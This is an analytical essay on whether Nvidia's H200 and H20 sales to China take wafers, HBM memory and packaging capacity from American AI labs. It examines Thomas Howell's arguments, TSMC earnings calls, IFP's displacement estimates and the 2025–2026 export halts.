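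A chip for China doesn't have to use all three inputs. In May 2025, Nvidia was working on a cheaper Blackwell-based chip for the Chinese market that used neither CoWoS nor HBM, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s New China AI Chip Reportedly Ditches TSMC’s CoWoS, HBM* (2025). Such a chip would compete with American labs' chips only for wafers.

### The case for separate supply chains

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer and consultant, argues the opposite in CSIS's *Export Controls*. He says the H200 and Rubin have "separate and distinct supply chains", with no practical way to shift production from one to the other. TSMC makes the H200 on its 5-to-4-nanometre process and Rubin on its 3-nanometre one. The chips use different generations of memory and different packaging, and Rubin's packaging is larger, so TSMC will have to restructure and expand its packaging capacity to make it. Howell concludes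 that Nvidia can make both chips as demand requires, and that stopping H200 exports would not produce more Rubins.

Howell adds that Nvidia has good reason to put American customers first. The US government's 25% charge on H200s bound for China makes domestic sales more attractive. Because both governments have restricted the trade, Nvidia can't plan on large volumes and is giving priority to newer chips for American customers. Howell also takes the Chinese government's wish to limit imports as a sign that it does not see the H200 as a national security advantage.

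This reflects Howell's broader objection to the government directing a private company's production. He recalls that American agencies once regulated prices and operations in transport and telecommunications, and that Washington began to abandon the practice in the 1970s because markets did better. He thinks export controls should serve narrow security purposes, not industrial policy. Someone could agree with all of that and still think that H200 sales to China leave American labs with fewer chips, so the manufacturing claim needs separate support.

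Howell is right about the process generations and that nobody can put an H200's parts into a Rubin, but he is wrong about the memory. He writes that the H200 uses "TSMC HBM3". TSMC doesn't make HBM, and the H200 has HBM3e, as CRN's *Nvidia’s H200 GPU To One-Up H100 With 141GB Of HBM3e* reported when Nvidia announced the chip. The mistake matters because he overlooks a supplier that the two chips share. He names SK Hynix as a source of Rubin's HBM4, and SK Hynix makes the dies for HBM3e and HBM4 on the same process. His argument works better for Samsung, the other supplier he names.

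TSMC says it was converting 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres in 2025 and was still doing so in July 2026, which contradicts the claim that there is no practical way to shift wafer production. Howell's point about packaging also weakens his argument. If TSMC has to restructure its packaging capacity for Rubin, the lines it now uses for H200s are an obvious place to start.

His remark about priorities has a similar problem, because Nvidia only needs to give Rubin priority over the H200 if both chips need the same limited resource. Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubins in March 2026, which would have been pointless if the supply chains were separate.

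The 25% charge is an incentive, but Nvidia might be able to pass it on. TechInsights argued in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) that scarcity could let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the charge or more. It also wrote that extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers", and named 4-nanometre wafers, CoWoS and HBM3e as the constraints to watch.

Howell compares the H200 only with Rubin, which is the largest gap in his case. American labs were still waiting for Blackwells in 2026, and most of the differences he cites shrink or disappear when the H200 is compared with those chips. The H200 and B200 are made on the same family of processes and use the same type of memory stack, and only their packaging clearly differs. Even if Howell were entirely right about Rubin, a Chinese order for H200s could still deprive an American lab of B200s.

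Howell's strongest point is that a few weeks of H200 production would be over before TSMC could convert a production line or SK Hynix could change its product mix. Customers begin discussing advanced wafer capacity with TSMC two to three years before production, according to IFP, and memory makers negotiate volumes six to twelve months ahead. IFP agrees that competition for capacity is more likely to leave American buyers with fewer chips if Chinese demand continues than if Nvidia makes one short run.

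IFP notes that TSMC's customers reserve capacity long in advance but decide much later which product to make with it. Nvidia could therefore switch its booked capacity between H200s and Blackwells much faster than TSMC could build or convert a production line.

The table lists the chips that compete with the H200 for each input, and its last row covers the H20's memory. The H20's position against Blackwell was the same as the H200's for wafers and packaging. The speeds are rough judgements from the evidence above, because neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish changeover times.

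| Input | Rival American chip | Kind of rivalry | How fast capacity can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Blackwell | Capacity, very close | Fairly fast for new wafers: TSMC changes settings and keeps its main tools |
| Logic wafers | Rubin | Capacity | Slowly: TSMC has to convert lines to 3 nanometres |
| Memory | B200 | Unit, if the stacks are fast enough | Almost at once: Nvidia chooses which chip gets the stacks |
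| Memory | Google TPU v7 | Unit | At the next supply contract, often 6–12 months ahead |
| Memory | Rubin | Capacity at SK Hynix and Micron, weaker at Samsung | Probably 6–12 months, unless bonding is the limit |
| Packaging | Google TPU v7, AMD MI355X | Unit, if TSMC packages the H200s | Quickly, but TSMC decides who gets the slots |
| Packaging | Blackwell and Rubin | Capacity, partial | Over several months, as TSMC shifts from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L |
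| Memory (H20) | H100 | Unit | Almost at once, though few American labs still wanted H100s |

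## How scarce has that capacity been, and can it grow to serve both markets?

Competition for an input matters only if the input is scarce, which is the second of IFP's conditions. If TSMC had had idle machines in 2026, it could have used them to make H200s for China at no loss to American labs. IFP judged in March 2026 that wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging were all scarce, although a shortage of any one of them would have met the condition.

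### Wafers

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has described a shortage on every earnings call since mid-2025. Futurum Group's *TSMC Q2 FY 2025 Earnings* quotes him as saying that July that 3-nanometre capacity would stay very tight for a couple of years. The 5-nanometre family, which TSMC uses to make both the H200 and Blackwell, was "also very tight". In November, according to IFP, he said demand for 3-nanometre wafers was about three times what TSMC could make. Some customers were reportedly offering double the usual price.

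The shortage continued through 2026. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in January, Wei said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". In July, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and his colleagues assumed that demand for the most advanced wafers was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called it "a very big gap", according to TSMC's transcript. In October he said the gap was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

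The threefold figure probably overstates the shortage, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more than they need. Wei himself discounts their forecasts, saying in July that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". But even if the analysts' lower guess is right, TSMC would have no idle machines.

The figure also refers to 3-nanometre wafers, whereas the H200 needs 4-nanometre ones, which belong to TSMC's 5-nanometre family. The evidence that these were scarce is good for the first half of 2026, when industry sources expected both the 5- and 3-nanometre lines to run at full capacity, according to IFP. It is weaker for the autumn. The 5-nanometre family's share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 33% in the second quarter to 28% in the third, while total revenue grew by 16%, so sales from those lines were roughly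 flat. Weaker demand could explain that, but so could TSMC's continuing conversion of 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production, which would hold down sales even if customers wanted every wafer.

AI companies can also get more wafers without any new factory if phone makers get fewer. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips would take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift would allow over 40% more AI chips even if TSMC's total 3-nanometre output stayed the same. A shift that large could not be repeated, because only 14% of the output would remain for everyone else in 2027.

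### Memory

All three HBM makers confirmed that they had sold their entire output for 2026, according to IFP. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that its HBM, ordinary memory and storage chips were all "essentially sold out" for 2026. In December, Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. Micron's figure covers more than HBM, but HBM uses the same basic kind of memory as laptops and phones, so a general shortage makes it harder for the makers to shift production to HBM.

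Nvidia's treatment of its gaming business also suggests this. It reportedly cancelled plans to release new gaming GPUs in 2026, which would be its first year without one in nearly 30 years. IFP also reports that Nvidia was expected to cut production of some existing models by 30% to 40% to free memory for AI chips. If so, Nvidia did have a little room to make more AI chips, at the expense of its gaming customers.

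New HBM capacity was coming slowly. Samsung planned to add nearly 50% to its HBM capacity by the end of 2026, mostly for HBM4, the type in Rubin. Since Samsung has about a fifth of the market, this would add only about 10% to world supply. SK Hynix and Micron were building new plants, but neither expected mass production there before 2027.

The signs for the second half of 2026 are indirect. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's own margin was 67.7%, which was unusually high. The memory company's margin suggests that buyers were bidding up memory prices. On TSMC's October call, an analyst still listed HBM among the things that could hold back AI, according to 张's transcript, and Wei said rising component prices were still hurting consumer electronics. Neither remark shows how large the HBM shortage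 was by then.

### Packaging

Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers' worth of CoWoS packaging for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output, according to IFP. In late 2025, TSMC reportedly couldn't give Google all the packaging it had requested through Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips. Even Nvidia reportedly said that CoWoS was oversubscribed until at least mid-2026, and that limited HBM supply was making it harder to produce Blackwell chips.

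In April 2026 Jensen Huang told Patel that CoWoS was "in fairly good shape" after the industry had "swarmed" the bottleneck for two years, doubling capacity several times. But three months later Wei said, "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

Both may have been right. A company that has reserved more than half the supply can have enough while its competitors go short, and demand may have outgrown the new capacity between April and July. I would still give Wei's remark more weight, because he made it while welcoming a competitor. When an analyst asked about Intel's rival packaging technology, Wei said he hoped it would succeed, since TSMC could then sell more wafers. Executives often tell investors that demand is strong, but they seldom wish a competitor well unless they can't serve their customers.

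### Why the scarcest input matters most

Suppose Nvidia has the following supplies for one quarter and wants to make only B200s.

| Input | Supply for the quarter | Needed per B200 | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 240,000 | 2 | 120,000 B200s |
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | 8 | 100,000 B200s |
| Packaging slots | 130,000 | 1 | 130,000 B200s |

Nvidia can make 100,000 B200s, because that is when the memory runs out. It has 40,000 dies and 30,000 packaging slots left over.

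Now a Chinese company orders 20,000 H200s, which need one die, six stacks and one slot each. For simplicity, assume any slot can package either chip. Nvidia has enough spare dies and slots, but it has to take the 120,000 memory stacks from the B200s, so it makes 15,000 fewer B200s. If the chip for China used ordinary memory instead of HBM, Nvidia could make all 20,000 with the spare dies and slots and still ship 100,000 B200s.

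In the same example, expanding the supply of one input can raise output by less than the expansion. If the memory makers supplied 50% more stacks, Nvidia would have memory for 150,000 B200s but dies for only 120,000, so its output would rise by 20%. Suppliers have to expand all three inputs together, or the shortage moves from one to another.

It is unclear which input was scarcest in late 2026, and it probably differed between companies. Wei's July remark suggests it was packaging for at least some of TSMC's customers. Nvidia had reserved a large amount of packaging capacity, so memory or wafers may have limited it more. Smaller shortages can also hold up production. For example, Wei said in July that TSMC was short of the machines that test finished chips.

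### Huang's case that shortages cure themselves

Huang thinks none of these shortages is permanent. When Patel asked how the industry could double its output of logic and memory every year, Huang answered that all of it was easy within two or three years and said, "You just need a demand signal." He said that if TSMC is convinced the demand will come, it will convince its toolmakers, and there will be plenty of tools in a few years.

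He was talking about Nvidia's growth in general, but the argument can extend to China. Chinese orders add to demand and bring in money. TSMC and the memory makers respond by building more capacity, which can later make chips for Americans. If Washington blocks the orders, that capacity might never be built, and American labs could end up with fewer chips than if they had shared capacity with Chinese buyers.

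The argument depends on how strongly supply responds to demand. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in price that caused it. If buyers offer 100% more for wafers and TSMC can make only 5% more that year, the elasticity is 0.05. If TSMC can make twice as many after four years of building, the elasticity over those four years is 1.

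A standard result shows what this means for other buyers. Let *s* be the elasticity of supply and *d* the elasticity of the other buyers' demand, ignoring its minus sign. When a new buyer enters a market with flexible prices, the others give up a fraction *d* / (*s* + *d*) of what the newcomer takes, and extra production covers the rest. With *d* at 0.5, the others give up 83% when *s* is 0.1, but only 20% when *s* is 2. (The others are buyers everywhere, not just in the United States.)

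The formula is only a guide here because TSMC doesn't let its prices rise until demand matches supply. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but his customers couldn't survive it. Instead, TSMC divides the wafers among its customers. When TSMC is at full capacity, each wafer for a new customer comes out of another customer's share.

### How quickly supply can respond

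A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, Wei said in January 2026. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but he expected this to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Most of the new wafers would come in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC was relying on getting more from its existing factories.

That effort seems to have added a fair amount of output. In January TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%. By October it expected about 44%, or roughly $17 billion more revenue than in the January forecast. Higher prices, a shift toward more expensive products and a cautious first forecast may explain some of the difference, but TSMC probably also made more wafers than it had planned. IFP assumes that the supply of HBM can't grow at all, and it presents its estimates of lost American chips as maximums. If memory makers were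 also able to increase output, the real losses would be smaller.

But this doesn't help Nvidia's case much. TSMC was already converting tools, shifting work between lines and raising productivity to serve its existing customers, and a Chinese order could not have noticeably increased these efforts. The extra wafers shortened everyone's wait, and any that went to a buyer in China left fewer for the other customers.

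An H200 that Nvidia made for China in 2026 used capacity that already existed, while any factory that the order helped to justify would open around 2028. American labs would lose capacity about two years before they gained any, which is a long time when Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two.

### Did the suppliers lack demand signals?

Some evidence supports Huang's view that suppliers invest when customers persuade them. He told Patel that Micron expanded its HBM business after he explained to its managers how large the AI market would become. TSMC also changed its plans. On the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst pointed out that revenue had grown 50% since its 2022 peak, but capital spending only about 10%. TSMC's finance chief replied that a company of its size was unlikely to raise spending suddenly in any one year.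 Three months later he announced an increase of 27% to 37% for 2026, and in July he raised the budget again, to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Part of the July increase only covered higher tool prices.

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the investment, because a mistake would be "a big disaster to TSMC". He had therefore spent three or four months asking cloud companies whether their demand was real. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich".

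TSMC already had plenty of orders, but it wanted confidence that demand would last until new factories opened. It got that mainly from large cloud companies. By January, those companies were also asking TSMC directly for capacity, though they normally buy their chips from designers such as Nvidia.

Once convinced, TSMC still faced limits that no order could remove quickly. It needed permits to start building its fourth factory and first packaging plant in Arizona. Wei said he worried about having enough electricity in Taiwan for TSMC's own expansion. In July the finance chief saw no bottleneck in the supply of tools. By October he was calling it tight, according to 张, though he said TSMC had planned ahead with the toolmakers. More orders from China would lengthen the queue for the same tools.

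Chinese money would not have made much difference either, because TSMC did not need customers to pay for its next factory. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, after nine months of record investment. Chip buyers do sometimes help to finance capacity. Some of TSMC's customers pay in advance to reserve it, and IFP found in a company filing that Nvidia had committed to $50.3 billion of manufacturing, supplies and capacity by October 2025. Patel put the total at almost $100 billion six months later. Such commitments reduce a supplier's risk, because the customer owes the money even if demand falls.

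The Chinese orders were also small compared with the total demand Nvidia expected. IFP estimated that the January export rule could allow sales of up to a million H200s, which would bring Nvidia about $27 billion at the reported price of about $27,000 each. Huang was forecasting at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027, so even the full million would have added less than 3%.

### Would anyone build a factory for these orders?

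A better version of the argument is that a second large market would make TSMC less likely to be left with empty factories if the AI boom ends. With dependable Chinese customers, TSMC might build more than it would for American customers alone. This could be true even if the Chinese orders were fairly small, because fear of a glut makes TSMC discount its customers' forecasts.

Chinese demand would support new factories only if it were dependable and held up when American demand fell. A general disappointment with AI would probably reduce both at once. Either government can also block the orders. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in the first weeks of 2026, halted production by early March while it waited for Beijing's approval, and was restarting it later that month. By November it had stopped shipping. A factory takes two to three years to build, so a company planning one could not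 rely on these orders.

TSMC seems to have planned its growth without counting on Chinese demand. In October 2025 an analyst asked Wei whether uncertainty over Chinese imports of Nvidia chips would reduce his long-term growth forecast. Wei answered that AI would grow dramatically even if the Chinese market was unavailable. The analyst then checked that TSMC still expected its AI revenue to grow by 40% a year or more with little business from China, and Wei said, "You are right." TSMC might have built more if it had been sure of Chinese customers, but nothing Wei said on these calls suggests that it held back for that reason.

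Chinese demand would give TSMC a reason to expand only if Nvidia booked additional capacity for China, as it reportedly planned to do. If Nvidia made H200s with capacity it had already reserved, TSMC would see a change of product but no increase in demand.

Orders for the H200 give TSMC especially little reason to add capacity because the chip is old. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a manufacturing process once it has reached its target, but was making an exception for 3 nanometres because demand was so strong. TSMC was shrinking its 5-nanometre capacity in Taiwan, so steady Chinese demand for the H200 would be more likely to keep some old lines running than to lead to new ones.

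## What happened when sales to China stopped and restarted?

Washington and Beijing have stopped or restarted Nvidia's Chinese sales several times since April 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to how many chips American buyers could get. Comparing what happened before and after each change therefore gives a rough test of whether Chinese orders displace American ones. If they do, stopping sales to China should free capacity that suppliers soon use for other customers, and restarting sales should reduce the capacity available to those customers.

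The comparison is rough because Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 while TSMC was expanding and converting its lines. Chinese sales were so small relative to that growth that real displacement might not show up in either company's totals.

### The H20, April to August 2025

When the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia was holding finished chips and had committed to buy parts for more. In a filing that month, it told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The charge came to $4.5 billion, and Kress said in May that it was smaller because Nvidia had been able to reuse some materials. That saved at most $1 billion, less than a fifth of the expected charge, so most of what Nvidia had bought or ordered for the H20 apparently could not be used in other products.

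Factory time is easier to reuse. In July, after Washington said it would grant licences, the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia had told Chinese customers its H20 supplies were limited. According to the report, the ban had forced Nvidia to cancel its booked capacity at TSMC, and TSMC had switched the lines to other chips for other customers. Huang said in Beijing that week that making new chips from scratch could take nine months.

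This is what we would expect from displacement. TSMC found other work for the lines within about three months, and Nvidia couldn't simply get them back. But the nine months are weak evidence of a shortage, because a chip takes months to make even in an idle factory and Nvidia had little reason to hurry. Reuters reported at the end of July that Nvidia still had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had just ordered 300,000 more from TSMC, so TSMC could apparently make room for them at some point.

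Neither company has named the customers that took over the lines. If The Information was right to call them "other customers", Nvidia lost at least some of the capacity altogether. Those customers may not have been AI companies, let alone American labs.

Sales barely resumed, so the restart didn't provide the better test it could have. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to pause work on it. Kress told investors in November that large orders had never come, according to Nvidia's transcript. Nobody could observe whether 300,000 new H20s would have displaced other chips.

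Nvidia reported about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. This is some evidence that demand for the H20 was not limited to China, although Nvidia did not name the customer, which may not have been American.

### The H200, December 2025 to March 2026

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and by January Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to IFP. Nvidia started making more and had added about 250,000 by early March. It then reportedly stopped production because Beijing had not approved the imports, and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, the platform built around its Rubin chips. Within weeks, Huang said H200 production was restarting.

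IFP calls the move "direct evidence" that the inputs for H200s would otherwise go to American orders. Of the three episodes, this one provides the best evidence that Nvidia can switch capacity from H200s to Rubin. The company had a better use for the capacity as soon as the Chinese sales were in doubt, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those sales took no supply from other customers.

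It is less clear what Nvidia moved. TSMC can't convert an H200 line for Rubin in a few days, but Nvidia could have quickly changed its bookings, ordering fewer H200 wafers and more Rubin wafers for later in the year. Any extra Rubins would have appeared months later. If Nvidia reversed the change when it restarted H200 production, the change may not have had time to affect many machines.

If an H200 takes roughly the nine months to make that Huang gave for the H20, TSMC must have started the wafers for any of the 250,000 chips finished by early March well before January, and perhaps before Trump approved the sales in December. Nvidia may have had unfinished dies in stock that needed only memory and packaging in 2026. IFP concludes that the 250,000 chips probably diverted capacity from the United States. That is more convincing for memory and packaging than for wafers, unless the figure includes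 chips that were still in production.

Nvidia was also due to increase Rubin production in 2026 whatever happened in China. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rubin brought in about $20 billion from August to October, its first quarter of volume shipments. Some of the capacity that Nvidia reportedly took from the H200 in March may have contributed to that revenue, but Nvidia had planned a launch on this scale long before Beijing delayed its approval.

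Nvidia may not have needed to make the new H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the stockpile there at about 600,000. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October would be roughly 90,000 more chips at the reported price of $27,000 each. The total, about 690,000, is slightly less than Nvidia had in stock before it started making more. Nvidia may have sold some of that stock elsewhere, so some of the new chips may well have gone to China or Hong Kong. But the existing stock could have covered everything that Beijing is known to have let in. If making the 250,000 additional chips did leave American buyers with fewer Blackwells or Rubins, Chinese companies gained little or nothing from it.

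Selling the 700,000 older chips, by contrast, used no new capacity. In March 2026, IFP found only weak public evidence that American buyers wanted them at the price China paid. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s, excluding those to China, had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the typical H200 rental price had risen from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, although rents for an ageing chip normally fall.

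### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. Nvidia still expected revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, up from $115.8 billion. Analysts had expected $125 billion, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026).

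If the halt freed useful capacity, Nvidia's other sales should rise more than they would have otherwise. At first sight, they do rise a lot. Without the $2.4 billion from China, Nvidia needs $16.6 billion more from its other business to reach $130 billion.

But the next quarter is a week longer than usual, according to *英伟达財报电话会* (刘, 2026), an abridged Chinese version of the earnings call. The table adjusts for the extra week, using the revenue figures Nvidia published with its results.

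| Quarter | Revenue | Weeks | Revenue per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April to late July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 13 | $7.4 billion |
| Late July to late October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 13 | $8.9 billion |
| Late October 2026 to end of January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 14 | $9.3 billion |

Under Nvidia's forecast, weekly revenue would rise by about 4%, after rising 20% the quarter before. Nvidia may be cautious, since it had forecast $108 billion for the quarter in which its revenue was $115.8 billion. The forecast is also too imprecise to show a shift of capacity away from China, because its margin of error, $3.9 billion either way, is larger than Nvidia's total licensed Hopper sales to China in the previous quarter.

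In its August forecast, Nvidia had also assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, but it then sold $2.4 billion of Hoppers there. Its other revenue still beat the middle of the forecast by more than $5 billion. This is weak evidence for Nvidia's claim that Chinese sales do no harm, because many of those Hoppers could have been in stock for months, in which case any effect on other production would have come much earlier.

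Kress also did not rule out all sales to China, since she referred only to licensed Hopper data-centre products. AsiaOne reported in November that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export limits. At list price, those orders come to more than $35 billion, over 14 times the quarter's Hopper sales. Nvidia may not deliver all the cards, and they may not need HBM or CoWoS. But they do need logic wafers, so Nvidia could stop selling Hoppers to China and still use more wafers for Chinese customers than before.

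The halt in shipments also freed no production capacity if Nvidia had already stopped making H200s for China, and Kress did not say whether it had. If the 600,000 finished chips in Hong Kong are still Nvidia's to sell, it could offer them to other customers. Demand for Hoppers has grown since IFP's assessment in March. According to 刘, Kress said customers were renewing multi-year Hopper rental contracts at up to twice the original price, and that every large cloud company Nvidia served was using its chips at full capacity. An American company might now want an H200 that it would have declined a year earlier, if it had somewhere to run it.

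None of the likely reasons for the halt involves a shortage of factory capacity, so the halt doesn't show that Nvidia needed the capacity for Americans. Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, since the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* points to heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese sales after Huang's departure. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

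Kress's comments about supply are more informative. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027 from 70% to 75%, and she attributed this partly to additional supply. The extra five percentage points are worth about $21 billion, based on revenue of about $424 billion in the current year. A year of Hopper sales to China at the latest rate would come to less than $10 billion. Freed capacity could be worth more than that if Nvidia used it for more expensive chips, but the company had also added packaging companies and suppliers of the base layers on which it mounts chips. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's supply agreements now run to the end of the decade.

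Kress also cited a $2.5 trillion backlog of contracts that cloud companies have signed with their own customers, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. This suggests that cloud companies would find customers for almost any additional chips they could install.

### Who would otherwise get the capacity?

The episodes in 2025 and early 2026 suggest that manufacturers can move capacity away from Chinese orders. They don't establish that American labs received that capacity, so they leave open whether IFP's third condition for displacement was met, which is that the inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for American users.

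IFP considers the condition very likely to hold in 2026. Its main evidence is that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where companies are also building most of the largest new sites. American cloud companies also said they were short of compute. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expected almost all of its Trainium3 chips to be committed by the middle of the year, and Google said that even its eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use.

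The displacement share is the share of a Chinese order's inputs that would otherwise have gone into chips for American users. IFP's 75% is a reasonable first estimate, but it describes where all existing compute is, and newly made chips may be distributed differently.

The true figure could be higher, because the 75% is a share of world compute, including China's, while freed capacity goes to buyers outside China. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, the American share of the rest would be 83%. The figure could also be lower, because other countries are buying quickly. According to 刘, Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI" (systems that governments sponsor for their own countries) nearly tripled in a year, while its total revenue doubled.

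The displacement share also depends on whether Nvidia keeps the capacity. In March 2026 it apparently did, by switching from H200s to Rubins. If three-quarters of those Rubins went to American sites, the displacement share would be 0.75. In 2025 Nvidia reportedly gave up its H20 capacity, and TSMC assigned it to others. Suppose that only 60% of such capacity goes to AI chips, and most of the rest to phones and laptops. The 60% is SemiAnalysis's estimate of AI chips' share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026. If three-quarters of those AI chips went to American sites, the displacement share would be 0.45.

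Nvidia now has more reason to keep its capacity. Its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by October 2026, compared with the $50.3 billion of manufacturing, supply and capacity commitments IFP found a year earlier. The two figures may not cover exactly the same things, but a company that owes its suppliers this much will usually try to use the capacity from a cancelled Chinese order for its other chips. So a displacement share nearer 0.75 than 0.45 seems more plausible for late 2026, at least for capacity Nvidia has already reserved.

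If Nvidia keeps the capacity, every major American cloud company and frontier lab could gain, because they all use Blackwells and Rubins. IFP singles out xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as especially exposed because it relies almost entirely on Nvidia. Capacity that Nvidia gives up could instead help Google and the labs that rent its TPUs.

As far as outsiders can tell, Nvidia doesn't reserve freed chips for American customers. Kress said it charges all customers on the same terms and allocates supply mainly by whether their sites are ready and their financing is in place, much as Huang described in April. A finished data centre in Japan could therefore get chips before an unfinished one in Texas.

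American AI labs get a smaller share of the chips than American users as a whole. Kress expected the leading frontier labs to account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue this year. That figure may not include chips that labs rent through cloud companies, so their real share may be considerably larger. But cloud companies also use Nvidia's chips for their own products and rent them to thousands of other businesses. Even if Nvidia made a chip for an American data centre in place of every H200 it didn't make for China, many of those chips would run something other than a frontier lab's models.

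## How much American compute does a chip sold to China cost?

How much compute American buyers lose depends first on whether Nvidia has already made the chip. Selling an H200 from stock uses no factory capacity, so American buyers lose at most that one H200. Making a new H200 uses capacity that could have gone into a faster chip, so American buyers can lose more compute than the Chinese buyer gains.

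### Chips sold from stock

Selling China a chip from stock takes no compute from American buyers if none of them would have bought it at the price China pays. In late 2025 it looked as if few would. Buyers outside China were then buying Hoppers so slowly that Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s would have lasted more than seven years. IFP cites a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells, so customers still wanted chips but apparently preferred to wait for the newer ones.

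But the H200s already in data centres were fully used, and their rents were rising. At the typical rent of $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025, a $27,000 chip rented out constantly would earn back its price in about nine months. The owner also has to pay for the server, building and electricity, but it is still surprising that cloud companies bought so few.

The likely explanation is that a new H200 needs space and electricity that its owner could use for a B200. The rental price is only a rough guide to demand, because it is the median on-demand rate at 28 cloud providers, and bulk customers may pay quite different rates.

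Purchase prices don't settle whether American companies would have bought the chips sold to China, because prices vary so much between buyers. Chinese companies reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 each, while American online sellers charged $30,000 to $34,000. But IFP's industry sources said some customers could get them for $17,000 to $19,000. A large cloud company that declined the chip at $19,000 loses nothing when a Chinese company pays $27,000. A smaller American company offered H200s at $34,000 might have bought some at $27,000.

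IFP counts a sale as a diversion if even one American buyer would have taken the chip at the Chinese price. This is a reasonable test of whether a sale did any harm, but not of how much. If China buys 500,000 H200s and American companies would have bought 5,000 of them at that price, the American companies lose at most 5,000. They lose those only if Nvidia would have offered them the lower price without the Chinese orders. Nvidia could have afforded to, since an H200's components cost about $3,480, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

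Selling the old stock therefore probably reduced American compute by almost nothing at the start of 2026. The reduction is likely to be larger for the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, now that customers are renewing Hopper rentals at up to twice the original price.

Nvidia did use scarce capacity when it made the original stock. Epoch AI assumes, with considerable uncertainty, that Nvidia completed 63% of the 700,000 chips in the second half of 2025, when memory was very scarce. Those roughly 440,000 H200s used enough memory for about 330,000 B200s. Blocking their sale to China in 2026 would not have recovered any of that memory. But if Nvidia expects that it can sell leftover chips to China, it has less reason to stop making an old model early.

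### New chips and the ratio of 1.7

For new production, IFP calculates the loss from the type of HBM3e stack that the H200 and B200 share.

1. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so one H200 uses the memory for 6/8 = 0.75 of a B200.
2. A B200 performs 4,500 trillion dense FP8 operations per second (teraflops), so 0.75 of one performs 3,375.
3. The Chinese buyer gets an H200, which performs 1,979.
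4. American buyers therefore lose 3,375 / 1,979, or about 1.7 times as much compute as China gains.

By this estimate, making 100,000 new H200s for China would deprive American buyers of up to 75,000 B200s. This is a maximum because IFP assumes a fixed supply of HBM. The ratio of 1.7 also holds only if every HBM stack not used in an H200 would go into a B200 for an American user.

Epoch AI's estimates broadly support the assumption about memory, at least for late 2025. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used an estimated 92% of the world's HBM in the third quarter and 97% in the fourth, so Nvidia could have gotten little extra memory for H200s by outbidding other kinds of customer. Epoch AI warns that the 97% figure is sensitive to how it dates Nvidia's inventory.

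HBM supply was still growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world market rose from $9.5 billion in the third quarter to $11.2 billion in the fourth. This is consistent with IFP's assumption, which is only that a Chinese order would not make supply grow faster.

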